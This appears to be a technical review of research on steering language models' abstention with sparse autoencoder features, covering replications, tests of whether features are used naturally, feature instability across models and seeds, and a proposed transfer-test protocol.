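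Che and Li tested the unknown-entity feature on 148 pairs of questions. Unedited Gemma abstained on 86 questions about unknown entities and 45 about known ones, a natural contrast of 41 questions, or 27.7 percentage points. When they installed the feature's values from the unknown-entity questions in the known-entity questions, 13 answers became abstentions and 8 abstentions became answers, a net gain of 5 abstentions. Installation, the net gain divided by the natural contrast, was therefore 5/41, or 0.12.

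### The published steering, scored again

Che and Li replicated both the features' association with whether an entity is known and the effect of steering on abstention. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. When they repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, with a coefficient of 400, abstention rose from 33.0 to 79.0 per cent. The increase was at least 42 percentage points for each of the four kinds of entity.

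A language model scored the replies, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. Counting the original stock phrases in the same replies gave a steered rate of 92.3 per cent instead of 79.0 and hardly changed the unsteered rate, so phrase counting inflated the effect of steering by about 13 points.

### Inside and beyond the natural range

In a sample of 400 ordinary questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118.

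To compare values inside and outside this range, Che and Li had to set the feature precisely, which takes more care than the usual account of steering suggests. Because the encoder vector w differs from the decoder direction d, adding α units of d raises the encoder's reading by α(w · d) rather than by α. For this feature w · d is about 0.28, so a push of 400 raises the reading by 113. Che and Li divided by this factor to reach their targets:

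h' = h + [(target − current reading) / 0.28] d

They edited only the last token of the name, in 400 new questions about unknown entities:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstentions | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | – |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value the published steering reaches | 196 of 400 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

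A high but natural value made almost no difference to abstention, and only the unnatural value clearly raised it, by 12 points. The published steering, which also adds the same vector at the later prompt tokens, raised it by 46 points. The two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but the gap is large, so roughly three-quarters of the published effect seems to require adding the vector at those later tokens.

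In a different test, the known-entity feature did not explain why Gemma answers more accurately when something is called by its common name. The test used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common name raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. Copying the entire residual stream from the common name's last token to the rare name's recovered nearly all of the gain (10.6 points), so the information that helps the model answer is present at that token. Copying only the feature's value recovered none of the gain (−0.2 points).

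Che and Li used a dense refusal direction to check whether natural values are too small to change anything. They computed the direction from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the stream's component along this direction to its average value on the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. This control is not an exact match, since it edits the last token of the prompt rather than the last token of the name, and an explicit instruction to refuse may affect the stream more strongly than an unfamiliar name does.

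### Dense directions in Gemma and Llama

The results might be weak because the SAE represents familiarity badly, not because the model doesn't use familiarity. Che and Li therefore ran the same tests on dense directions computed from known and unknown names at layer 15. They also tested 147 SAE features for grammatical agreement, which help Pythia-70M, a very small research model, choose between "is" and "are".

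| 95% intervals in brackets | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B, dense direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
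| Pythia-70M, 147 agreement features | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

All four intervals for the single Gemma features include zero. The data rule out either feature accounting for most of the difference between known and unknown entities at this token. With only 148 pairs, however, a moderate contribution remains possible, and installing the unknown-entity feature could account for up to about a third of the contrast.

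In Llama, installing the unknown entities' values along the dense directions in questions about known entities raised abstentions from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 for real unknown entities. Removing those values from questions about unknown entities lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with a large effect from removing the values and a small one from installing them.

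Either pattern can arise from the way a model combines two signals. If either signal is enough to cause abstention, switching one on makes the model abstain, but switching one off does nothing while the other remains, as in Llama. If the model needs both signals, switching one off prevents abstention, but switching one on achieves little, as in Gemma. Llama's weak rescue doesn't fit this explanation well, because restoring either signal should bring abstention back. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for an edit, which would make both removal and rescue understate what the direction contributes.

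The grammar features show that SAE features can pass these tests. But the comparison favors them because it sets 147 features at six places in a tiny model against one feature at one place. One can't infer from it how well a well-chosen set of entity features would do.

In the grammar experiment, Che and Li also tried a second way of writing values into the model, which adjusts the residual stream until the SAE encodes it as the requested values. This matched those values far more closely than simply adding decoder directions, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers use the residual stream, not the SAE's encoding of it, so an edit that matches the requested values more closely can still have less of the intended effect on the model.

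### Why strong steering can work anyway

Raising the unknown-entity feature far above its normal values has a large effect on abstention, but values within the normal range have almost none. One explanation is that very high values activate parts of the model that the feature doesn't ordinarily affect. For example, a neuron in a later layer might promote apologies but stay inactive until its input from this feature exceeds 50. The feature never gets past about 32 on real questions, so the neuron would play no part in deciding whether to abstain. Raising the feature to 118 would activate the neuron and make the model apologise. The experiment would then be causing abstention through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on real questions.

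Che and Li favour an account of this kind and connect it with earlier work on "dormant pathways", but their results can be explained without it. Moving the feature from its median to the natural target takes about 38 units of the decoder direction, and moving it to the high target takes about 400. If abstention rose in proportion to the size of the edit, the smaller edit should produce about a tenth of the larger edit's 12-point effect, or 1.1 points. The measured change was 1.5 points. The feature may therefore have the same weak influence per unit at every strength, noticeable only when the edit is about ten times larger. In either case, the feature's ordinary variation explains little of the model's behaviour. Testing more values between 32 and 118 would help distinguish a threshold from a proportional effect.

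A related result covers the whole residual stream rather than one feature. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. The squared distance between the steered state on one prompt and the ordinary state on another is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They construct parameters for which it is not zero, which rules out the first case. An exact match between the two states therefore has probability zero in a randomly initialised model, and an earlier result extends this to models after ordinary training. Because the possible prompts are countable, the probability that any of them produces a match is also zero.

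Their theorems cover random vectors and differences of means, not trained decoder directions, though there is no obvious reason why these would be an exception. The more serious limitation is that the theorems concern exact equality. A steered state that differed from a natural one only in the ninth decimal place would count as unreachable, even if the model behaved identically. The theorems therefore apply to small edits as much as to large ones, and probably to installation too, since putting one natural value into an otherwise unchanged stream can make an unnatural combination. Che and Li acknowledge this about their own tests.

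In the accompanying experiments, Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, token by token, on three models with up to about a billion parameters. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers forced it to pick the nearest tokens, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model then behaved as if nobody had steered it. These tests used 10 prompts for each of two dense vectors, neither for knowledge abstention.

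Prompts and steering vectors may produce similar replies in different ways. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of steering and finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. Learning a separate steering strength for each token came closer to that effect and also steered better. An instruction to abstain when unsure can likewise act differently on different tokens, whereas a fixed vector acts on every token in the same way.

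### Recognising an invented name and declining to answer

A direction that detects unfamiliar names may not make the model decline if the model represents familiarity and abstention separately. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. One SAE feature at layer 22 was active on 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying this feature by up to 50 times changed no refusals, and the model gave two fewer correct answers. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which also separated them perfectly, made the model invent more answers.

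Many of the invented names look invented, which makes perfect detection less impressive. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934 for telling real from fabricated entities in four models with 11 to 14 billion parameters. It also cautions that a model can encode that an entity exists without encoding any useful facts about it.

The failed amplification also seems to conflict with the strong steering that Che and Li reproduced in the same model. But the features differ, and a vector added at layer 22 of 26 has few later layers to affect. Multiplying a feature's activation also has no effect on names that don't activate it.

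Galeone and colleagues attribute the gap between detection and control to the angle between two directions in the model. They built a detection direction from the model's output weights by averaging the vectors for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately" and "I", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They built a refusal direction the same way from other word lists. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They take this consistency as evidence that detecting and acting are separate in general.

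The word lists may explain it better. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the subtracted side of both, while "It" is promoted in one and subtracted in the other. If all word vectors had equal length and were perpendicular to one another, these overlaps alone would give:

cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) = 0.11

This estimate is rough because real word vectors are neither equal nor perpendicular, but it implies that the choice of words would produce a cosine of about 0.12 in almost any model. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. In their tests, Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined every question about an invented entity, while Gemma usually made up an answer.

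Their steering results are more interesting than the angle. They rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and added it at layers 20 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Questions | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real entities (55) | None wrongly refused | One wrongly refused |

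This is selective abstention on a small scale, since correct refusals rose sharply with almost no over-refusal. The rotation may contribute little to this result. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18. The method uses no SAE. Its vector comes from the output weights and acts in the last few layers, so it probably works much like the logit bias tested on UNK-VQA, by raising the logits of opening words such as "Unfortunately".

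Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, also found that SAE features were better for detecting wrong answers than for controlling them. They tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers trained on SAE features predicted errors moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers screened out features that seemed to track the prompt's format or the answer letters. They then changed the remaining features one at a time, setting each to zero or to its average, or raising it by up to four standard deviations.

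On the text of the questions and options, these edits corrected 0.19 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random features. The difference is statistically detectable but of no practical use. Across 41,280 interventions, the chosen features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The experiment measured correctness rather than abstention, so it does not rule out such features helping a model decide when to abstain.

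### Control without an explanation

A developer may not care whether Gemma normally uses the unknown-entity feature, because the feature's direction is useful if adding it makes the model abstain at the right times. Che and Li's results don't contradict this, and their replication of the published steering confirms that the direction gives strong control. The audit does, however, undermine the explanation that Gemma abstains because this feature signals to later layers that the name is unfamiliar.

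Whether the model uses the feature bears indirectly on reliability. Developers can measure over-refusal and lost accuracy in a steered model without understanding the mechanism, but they cannot test every kind of question. If steering worked by strengthening a signal the model already uses, we could expect it to preserve some of the distinctions the model already makes. Steering through some other pathway gives no such assurance, so developers have to rely more on testing.

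A gate can work even if the model doesn't use the feature, as long as the feature is associated with what the gate is meant to detect. The audit's evidence of that association is only mildly encouraging. The unknown-entity feature has an AUROC of 0.745, which means it ranks about a quarter of pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, so a gate that relied on it alone would often be wrong.

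Evidence that the model uses a feature would also not make that feature safe to add everywhere. The Llama direction has the highest sufficiency strength of the entity representations that Che and Li tested, but installing it raised the model's abstention rate on questions about known entities from 30 to 70 per cent.

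## Why results fail to transfer across models and prompt sets

Che and Li's tests of dense entity directions gave almost opposite results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Results for a single model also change with the questions. Researchers have measured some of the possible causes in abstention experiments. They have measured others only in different tasks, so the role of those causes in abstention is still conjecture.

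### Different dictionaries for one model

Feature numbers are specific to each SAE. Feature 22373 of the Phi-3 Mini SAE is unrelated to feature 22373 of a Llama SAE, so O'Brien and colleagues had to search again when they changed models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two SAEs for the same model contain the same features in a different order. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

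Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent, and in a comparison of nine of these, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, as O'Brien and colleagues' SAE does, shared fewer features than SAEs that penalise total activation. The developers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weak evidence that their features are stable.

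Even a shared feature may have different steering effects. If its two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding 400 units along one moves the activation 280 units along the other and about 286 units at right angles to it.

The features that fail to recur may not matter much individually. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The average feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded mainly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the model's predictions. But as a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. If abstention depended on such a region, a new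 SAE would still represent it, but perhaps without a single feature that matched the published one.

In some models, the features that look most important are the least stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they removed each one, then checked how many of the top 50 recurred under another seed. The share was 87 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, 92 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 6 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B.

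Researchers trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5 7B, these put 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different groups of features, and each training run learns a different one. The features in a group also cancel one another's contributions in other directions, so removing one damages the model's predictions and makes that feature look important. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top features recurred in the affected models.

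This is consistent with the GPT-2 result. Only about 1 per cent of the features rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, important features were slightly more likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, which would seldom include many of the top 50.

Gemma 2, the usual model for entity experiments, is therefore a favourable case. None of these three studies measured refusals, so it is a conjecture that the seed matters for abstention. Hasanov and colleagues' stability test used three seeds to vary the mining examples but kept the same SAE. If each of Dr. No's six features had a 75 per cent chance of recurring in a new SAE, independently of the others, all six would recur about 18 per cent of the time (0.75⁶). A new search might find other features that work equally well, but that needs testing.

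### Features with similar effects in three radiology models

SAE features from different models cannot be matched by index number, but they might still have similar functions. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, looked for such similarities in RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write reports on chest X-rays. They trained separate SAEs for each model. At each steered layer, they selected about 500 features whose activation differed most between reports with many errors and those with few. They then removed each feature in turn while the model wrote 100 reports. A language model counted four kinds of error: invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. They put features whose removal reduced errors on a "suppress" list and those whose removal increased errors on a "boost" list.

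To steer a model, they set the suppress features to zero, doubled the boost features, and added the resulting change to the residual stream:

h' = h + α × (decoded features after editing − decoded features before editing)

For each pair of models, they compared which kinds of error the top 100 features on each list affected. Their measure, weighted Jaccard similarity, divides the sum of the smaller entries in two profiles by the sum of the larger ones, so identical profiles score 1:

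| Similarity, with 95% interval | Boost features | Suppress features |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.75) | 0.42 (0.33 to 0.50) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.56 to 0.94) | 0.58 (0.45 to 0.71) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.62) |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models share directions that improve quality, while each has its own directions linked to hallucination. Their evidence supports only a narrower claim, because they compared error profiles rather than directions, and two models could have the same profile while using unrelated mechanisms. Their intervals come from resampling only four layers, and the intervals for RadVLM and CheXOne overlap, although they report that none do.

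Noise may also explain part of the difference. At layer 16 of RadVLM, removing the strongest boost feature for missed findings added 37 missed findings per 100 reports, while removing the strongest suppress feature prevented only 9. Small effects are hard to measure in 100 reports, so more suppress features than boost features were probably selected by chance. Chance selections would differ between models.

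The result suggests that researchers may need to search each model separately for the features that lead it to make unsupported claims. The study did not measure abstention, so extending this to abstention is conjecture. Steering also did not make RadVLM more reluctant to report findings. The model missed 654 fewer findings but invented 1,112 more, and its total errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014.

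The main quality score still improved, because it is the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus errors. For example, a report with 4 matches and 6 errors scores 40 per cent. If steering turns one missed finding into a match and adds two invented findings, the report has 5 matches and 7 errors and scores 41.7 per cent.

The researchers then applied the same SAEs, features and strength to a second collection of X-rays of almost the same size. Total errors had risen by 635 on the first collection but fell by 713 on the second. The same steering settings can therefore increase errors on one set of inputs and reduce them on another.

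### One coefficient, different strengths

The effect of adding 400 units of a direction depends on how long the residual stream already is. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report its average length at several layers of RadVLM. The table shows what 400 units, a coefficient that Ferrando and colleagues used in Gemma 2, would do at those layers if the added vector were perpendicular to the stream:

| Layer of RadVLM | Average length of the stream | Added vector, relative to that length | Original content after normalisation |
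|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 12.9 | 8% |
| 16 | 49 | 8.2 | 12% |
| 24 | 128 | 3.1 | 30% |
| 28 | 244 | 1.6 | 52% |
| 35 | 1,412 | 0.3 | 96% |

The same steering coefficient would overwhelm the residual stream at layer 8 but barely change it at layer 35. In Gemma 2, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

Dividing the coefficient by the average activation length makes studies easier to compare, but massive activations can distort that average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they occur mainly at the first token. When Delisle and Tan left that token out, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 per cent. Researchers should therefore measure the length at the tokens they steer.

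Safety refusal experiments are direct evidence that raw steering strengths do not transfer between models. Phi-3 Mini kept its mathematical ability with two refusal features clamped to 4, while Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all of it with one feature clamped to 4. Different residual-stream norms could plausibly explain this, but that is unproven because SAEs can also differ in how they scale activations.

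Measuring steering strength in relative units doesn't remove the need for tuning either. In the radiology study, α multiplies a change that already grows with the features' activations, but the best settings still differed between models: α = 0.2 with 20 features in RadVLM, 0.5 with 10 in LLaVA-Rad, and 0.5 with 100 in CheXOne.

### Layers, architecture and training

Layer numbers are no easier to transfer than coefficients. Layer 24 is near the end of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but less than a third of the way through a model with 80. Choosing the same relative depth is a sensible start, but Hasanov and colleagues used different layers of the same model for different benchmarks. Their abstention experiments therefore show that the layer needs to be chosen again for a new benchmark.

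Ferrando and colleagues found weaker entity effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. Their experiments don't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size, depth and training, and Llama also has a different architecture.

Training affects how often a model abstains before steering, and therefore how much steering can add. On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised correct abstentions by 38 points in Qwen3.5-2B and by 17 in LLaVA, which had started higher. Both models ended at about 50 per cent.

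The same effect can thus produce different gains in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. In Che and Li's replication, steering raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent, a gain of 46 points. That is a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations on the bell-curve scale used earlier for d′. Qwen started at 83.3 per cent on MuSiQue, and the same shift from there would end at 98.7 per cent, a gain of 15 points.

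Ferrando and colleagues' results show this ceiling for abstention, since unsteered Llama already declined most of their questions about unknown entities. The idea that safety training in particular creates the ceiling is a conjecture. Testing it would require steering versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

### A large model that corrects itself

A model may also recover from steering while it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) studied this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate probability, and steered it with SAE features for unrelated topics. They added each feature's direction at every generated token, at a strength chosen for that feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another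 language model split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 steered replies, and in 3.8 per cent of all replies the final attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved after a restart in less than 1 per cent of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. In one case, a feature for body positions led Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then announced a mistake and gave a better explanation, but included an irrelevant reference to optics.

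Comparing replies paired with the right prompt to replies paired with the wrong one gave 26 features that might be involved in the restarts. Setting all of them to zero reduced the share of replies with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features of similar frequency and strength produced no such fall, and the effect also appeared on 20 new prompts. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three-quarters of the restarts occurred without them.

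The model may detect the problem from its own text alone. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those corrections succeeded. In the matched comparison with steering left on, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of the corrections succeeded. Steering thus both caused the error and made recovery harder.

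Self-correction could weaken abstention steering in large models. A steered model might say that it lacks the information and then give the answer anyway. This is conjecture, because the study steered models towards irrelevant topics, and an unnecessary "I don't know" may not trigger the same correction. Explicit corrections at a rate of 3.8 per cent would have little effect on a 46-point rise in abstention. Recovery without an explicit correction could be more common, but the scoring method cannot detect it. The experiment does not show that model size causes self-correction, since Llama 3.3 70B also differs from the other models in its training.

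### Different reasons for abstaining

Changing the questions can hurt results as much as changing the model. A question may be unanswerable because the model never learned the fact, a premise is false, or the evidence is incomplete, and the model may represent these situations with different features. For abstention, changing the questions is the best-measured cause of failure within a single model. Hasanov and colleagues needed separate settings for their two visual benchmarks and saw no benefit on MuSiQue. Heindrich and colleagues' features for answerable questions about passages did badly on yes-or-no questions.

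In the radiology study, removing a single feature could reduce one kind of error and increase another. Removing feature 1925 at layer 16 of RadVLM added 37 missed findings per 100 reports but prevented 8 wrong locations. For 80 of the 500 features tested at that layer, removal reduced invented findings but increased missed ones. Results from a test set made up mostly of one kind of error would be misleading for such features.

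### Activations the autoencoder rebuilds badly

An SAE learns from a particular collection of activations and may represent others poorly. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used this to decide when to steer. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels, and they amplified all the SAE features that were active on an image. For each image, they measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

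FVU = (squared distance between h and its reconstruction) / (squared distance between h and the average activation)

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 is worse than replacing every activation with the average. They left an image unsteered if its FVU was above a threshold, which they set without labels from the distribution of FVU on training images.

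The table gives results for one SAE trained on the first three image sets, with a threshold at the 99th percentile:

| Accuracy | No steering | Always steered | Steered only if FVU is low | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.63% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64% | 59.73% | 58.65% | 98.63% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76% | 48.81% | 51.79% | 0.62% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.09% |
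| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 6.97% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.76% | 23.82% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.52% |

The gate prevented the large losses on aircraft, birds and scenes, mostly by turning steering off. On Caltech101, it also removed most of the gain. Low reconstruction error did not always mean that steering was safe. With a stricter threshold, the gate still steered 54 per cent of the EuroSAT images, and accuracy fell to 30.39 per cent, lower than when all or none of the images were steered.

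On Tiny-ImageNet, the gate at a looser threshold left only 0.66 per cent of the images unsteered, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than with constant steering. If nothing else changed, accuracy could differ by at most 0.66 points, so the two results probably come from different runs.

It is a conjecture that such a gate would help with abstention, and whether it does probably depends on the intervention. Adding a fixed decoder direction does not use the reconstruction, so a poor reconstruction cannot change the vector being added. But clamping and gates such as Dr. No's depend on the features' activations, which may mean little on unfamiliar prompts.

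Massive activations would complicate calculating the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in language models. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The FVU's denominator would mostly reflect the size of the massive activation, so a gate should exclude the dominant direction from both the numerator and the denominator.

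### One direction, different effects on each prompt

A fixed direction can change the output differently on each prompt. Let F be the log-probability that the reply begins with an apology. For a small coefficient α:

change in F ≈ α × (d · g)

Here g is the gradient of F, which measures how sensitive F is to each dimension of the stream. Because g depends on the prompt, adding the same direction d may produce a large, small or negative change in F. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses this approximation and notes that the result of a larger edit also depends on how the gradient changes over the course of the edit. It adds that a feature with a stronger signal during the search need not have a larger effect when someone intervenes on it.

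Before the recent SAE studies, Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025) had found that steering effects varied between inputs and sometimes ran against the intended direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which examines individual SAE features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, and compared the directions of those changes.

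Few features had consistent effects. Across three SAEs, 10,632 features linked to recalling a city's country had enough data for the test, but only 25 changed the scores in nearly the same direction each time. Of 239 features linked to tasks such as copying and rule-following, 3 had effects in a consistent direction. Yet these task features did affect the model's performance. Removing nine of them from one SAE cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing similar random sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

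The low counts partly reflect strict criteria, since more than half of the country features fitted none of the researchers' categories. Abstention features may also be more consistent than these, though the study did not test this. A feature for copying has to promote a different word in each prompt, whereas one for declining could promote the same apology every time.

There is some direct evidence that the effect on abstention varies. When Che and Li installed the unknown-entity feature's values, the net gain of 5 abstentions came from 21 changes in behaviour. The installed value also differed between pairs, however, which may explain some of the variation.

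The average effect of steering can depend on the mix of prompts in the test set. Suppose steering raises abstention by 40 points on one type of prompt and lowers it by 10 on another. If 80 per cent of the test prompts are of the first type, the average effect is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 points. If only 20 per cent are, it is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. Studies using these two test sets would disagree about whether steering works, even with the same model and feature.

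### Scores that depend on wording

Some apparent failures to transfer may come from the scoring. Suppose a model abstains on a share r of questions. A list of stock phrases catches a share s of those abstentions and wrongly counts a share f of the other replies. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose two models both abstain on half the questions. If the phrase list catches 95 per cent of the first model's abstentions and 60 per cent of the second's, with no false matches, the measured abstention rates are 47.5 and 30 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how the models word their replies.

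Steering can change f as well. In Che and Li's replication, phrase counting gave steered Gemma 2 2B an abstention rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the language-model judge did. The judge classed 21 per cent of the steered replies as not abstaining. If the judge was right, at least 63 per cent of those replies contained a stock phrase. Checking the phrase list only on unsteered replies would have missed the problem, because the two methods almost agreed there.

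This error is measured for abstention in one model, and its size plausibly changes with the model and the wording of the prompt. A language-model judge also needs checking. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery without an explicit restart, but dropped it from their main results because it scored such cases far higher than human raters did.

### Steering the prompt or the reply

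Results from steering the prompt may not hold for steering the generated tokens, or vice versa. Ferrando and colleagues steered selected prompt tokens, and Hasanov and colleagues steered the whole prompt. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered each generated token, as did McKenzie and colleagues. The choice of features can also depend on where activations are measured. Cho and colleagues used activations during generation to choose features for CorrSteer, while Hasanov and colleagues used those at the last prompt token.

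The difference matters most at the start of the reply, because a model computes the first word at the last prompt token. An intervention that begins only when the model processes its own output therefore cannot change that word. It would have no effect on a multiple-choice test that scores a single letter, and it could not make a reply open with "Unfortunately". Yap found no effect from steering only generated tokens, which is consistent with this, though his test could have missed a moderate effect.

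Prompt-only steering has a different weakness. It affects later tokens only through attention, so the model may still answer. The self-correction experiment gives some support for this concern, because the unsteered model recovered from an off-topic beginning more often and more successfully than the steered one. Steering every generated token keeps the intervention active but also disturbs every word, sometimes severely, as in Xie's repeated "Since Since Since".

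Experiments on knowledge abstention have measured how much the steering position matters. Most of the effect that Che and Li replicated seems to require steering both the name and the tokens that end the instruction. Comparing prompt-only and generation-only steering directly, with the same abstention feature and questions, would show how far results for one apply to the other.

### A transfer test

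Transfer to new prompts and transfer to new models need separate tests, because a second model has to have its own features:

| | New prompts, same model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | SAE, features, layer, token positions, strength and gate threshold | Search questions, selection rule, choice of token positions, range of settings and validation questions |
| Retune | Nothing | Features, layer, strength and gate threshold |
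| Test on | Question types that played no part in the search | The same test questions |

A researcher who finds a feature using questions about unknown entities could test it on questions with false premises, questions with a missing detail, and passages that lack the necessary evidence. Each test set should pair unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. With 400 questions of each kind, the standard error of the abstention rate on either kind is at most 2.5 percentage points. Hasanov and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which uses a single fixed setting, already follows part of this plan.

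The researcher should also repeat the search with a second SAE trained on the same model from a different random seed. If the new features produce similar abstention, the method does not depend on one particular SAE, even if the two sets of features differ.

To measure how much performance a frozen setting loses, the researcher can tune a separate setting on validation questions from each new set. With U as the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains:

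share of gain kept = (U with the frozen setting − U unsteered) / (U with the retuned setting − U unsteered)

Both settings should meet the same limit on lost correct answers, for example 2 percentage points. If the unsteered model abstains on 40 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the frozen setting on 55 per cent and the retuned setting on 70 per cent, the frozen setting keeps half of the retuned setting's gain. When the retuned setting gains almost nothing, this ratio means little, and the researcher should report only the abstention rates.

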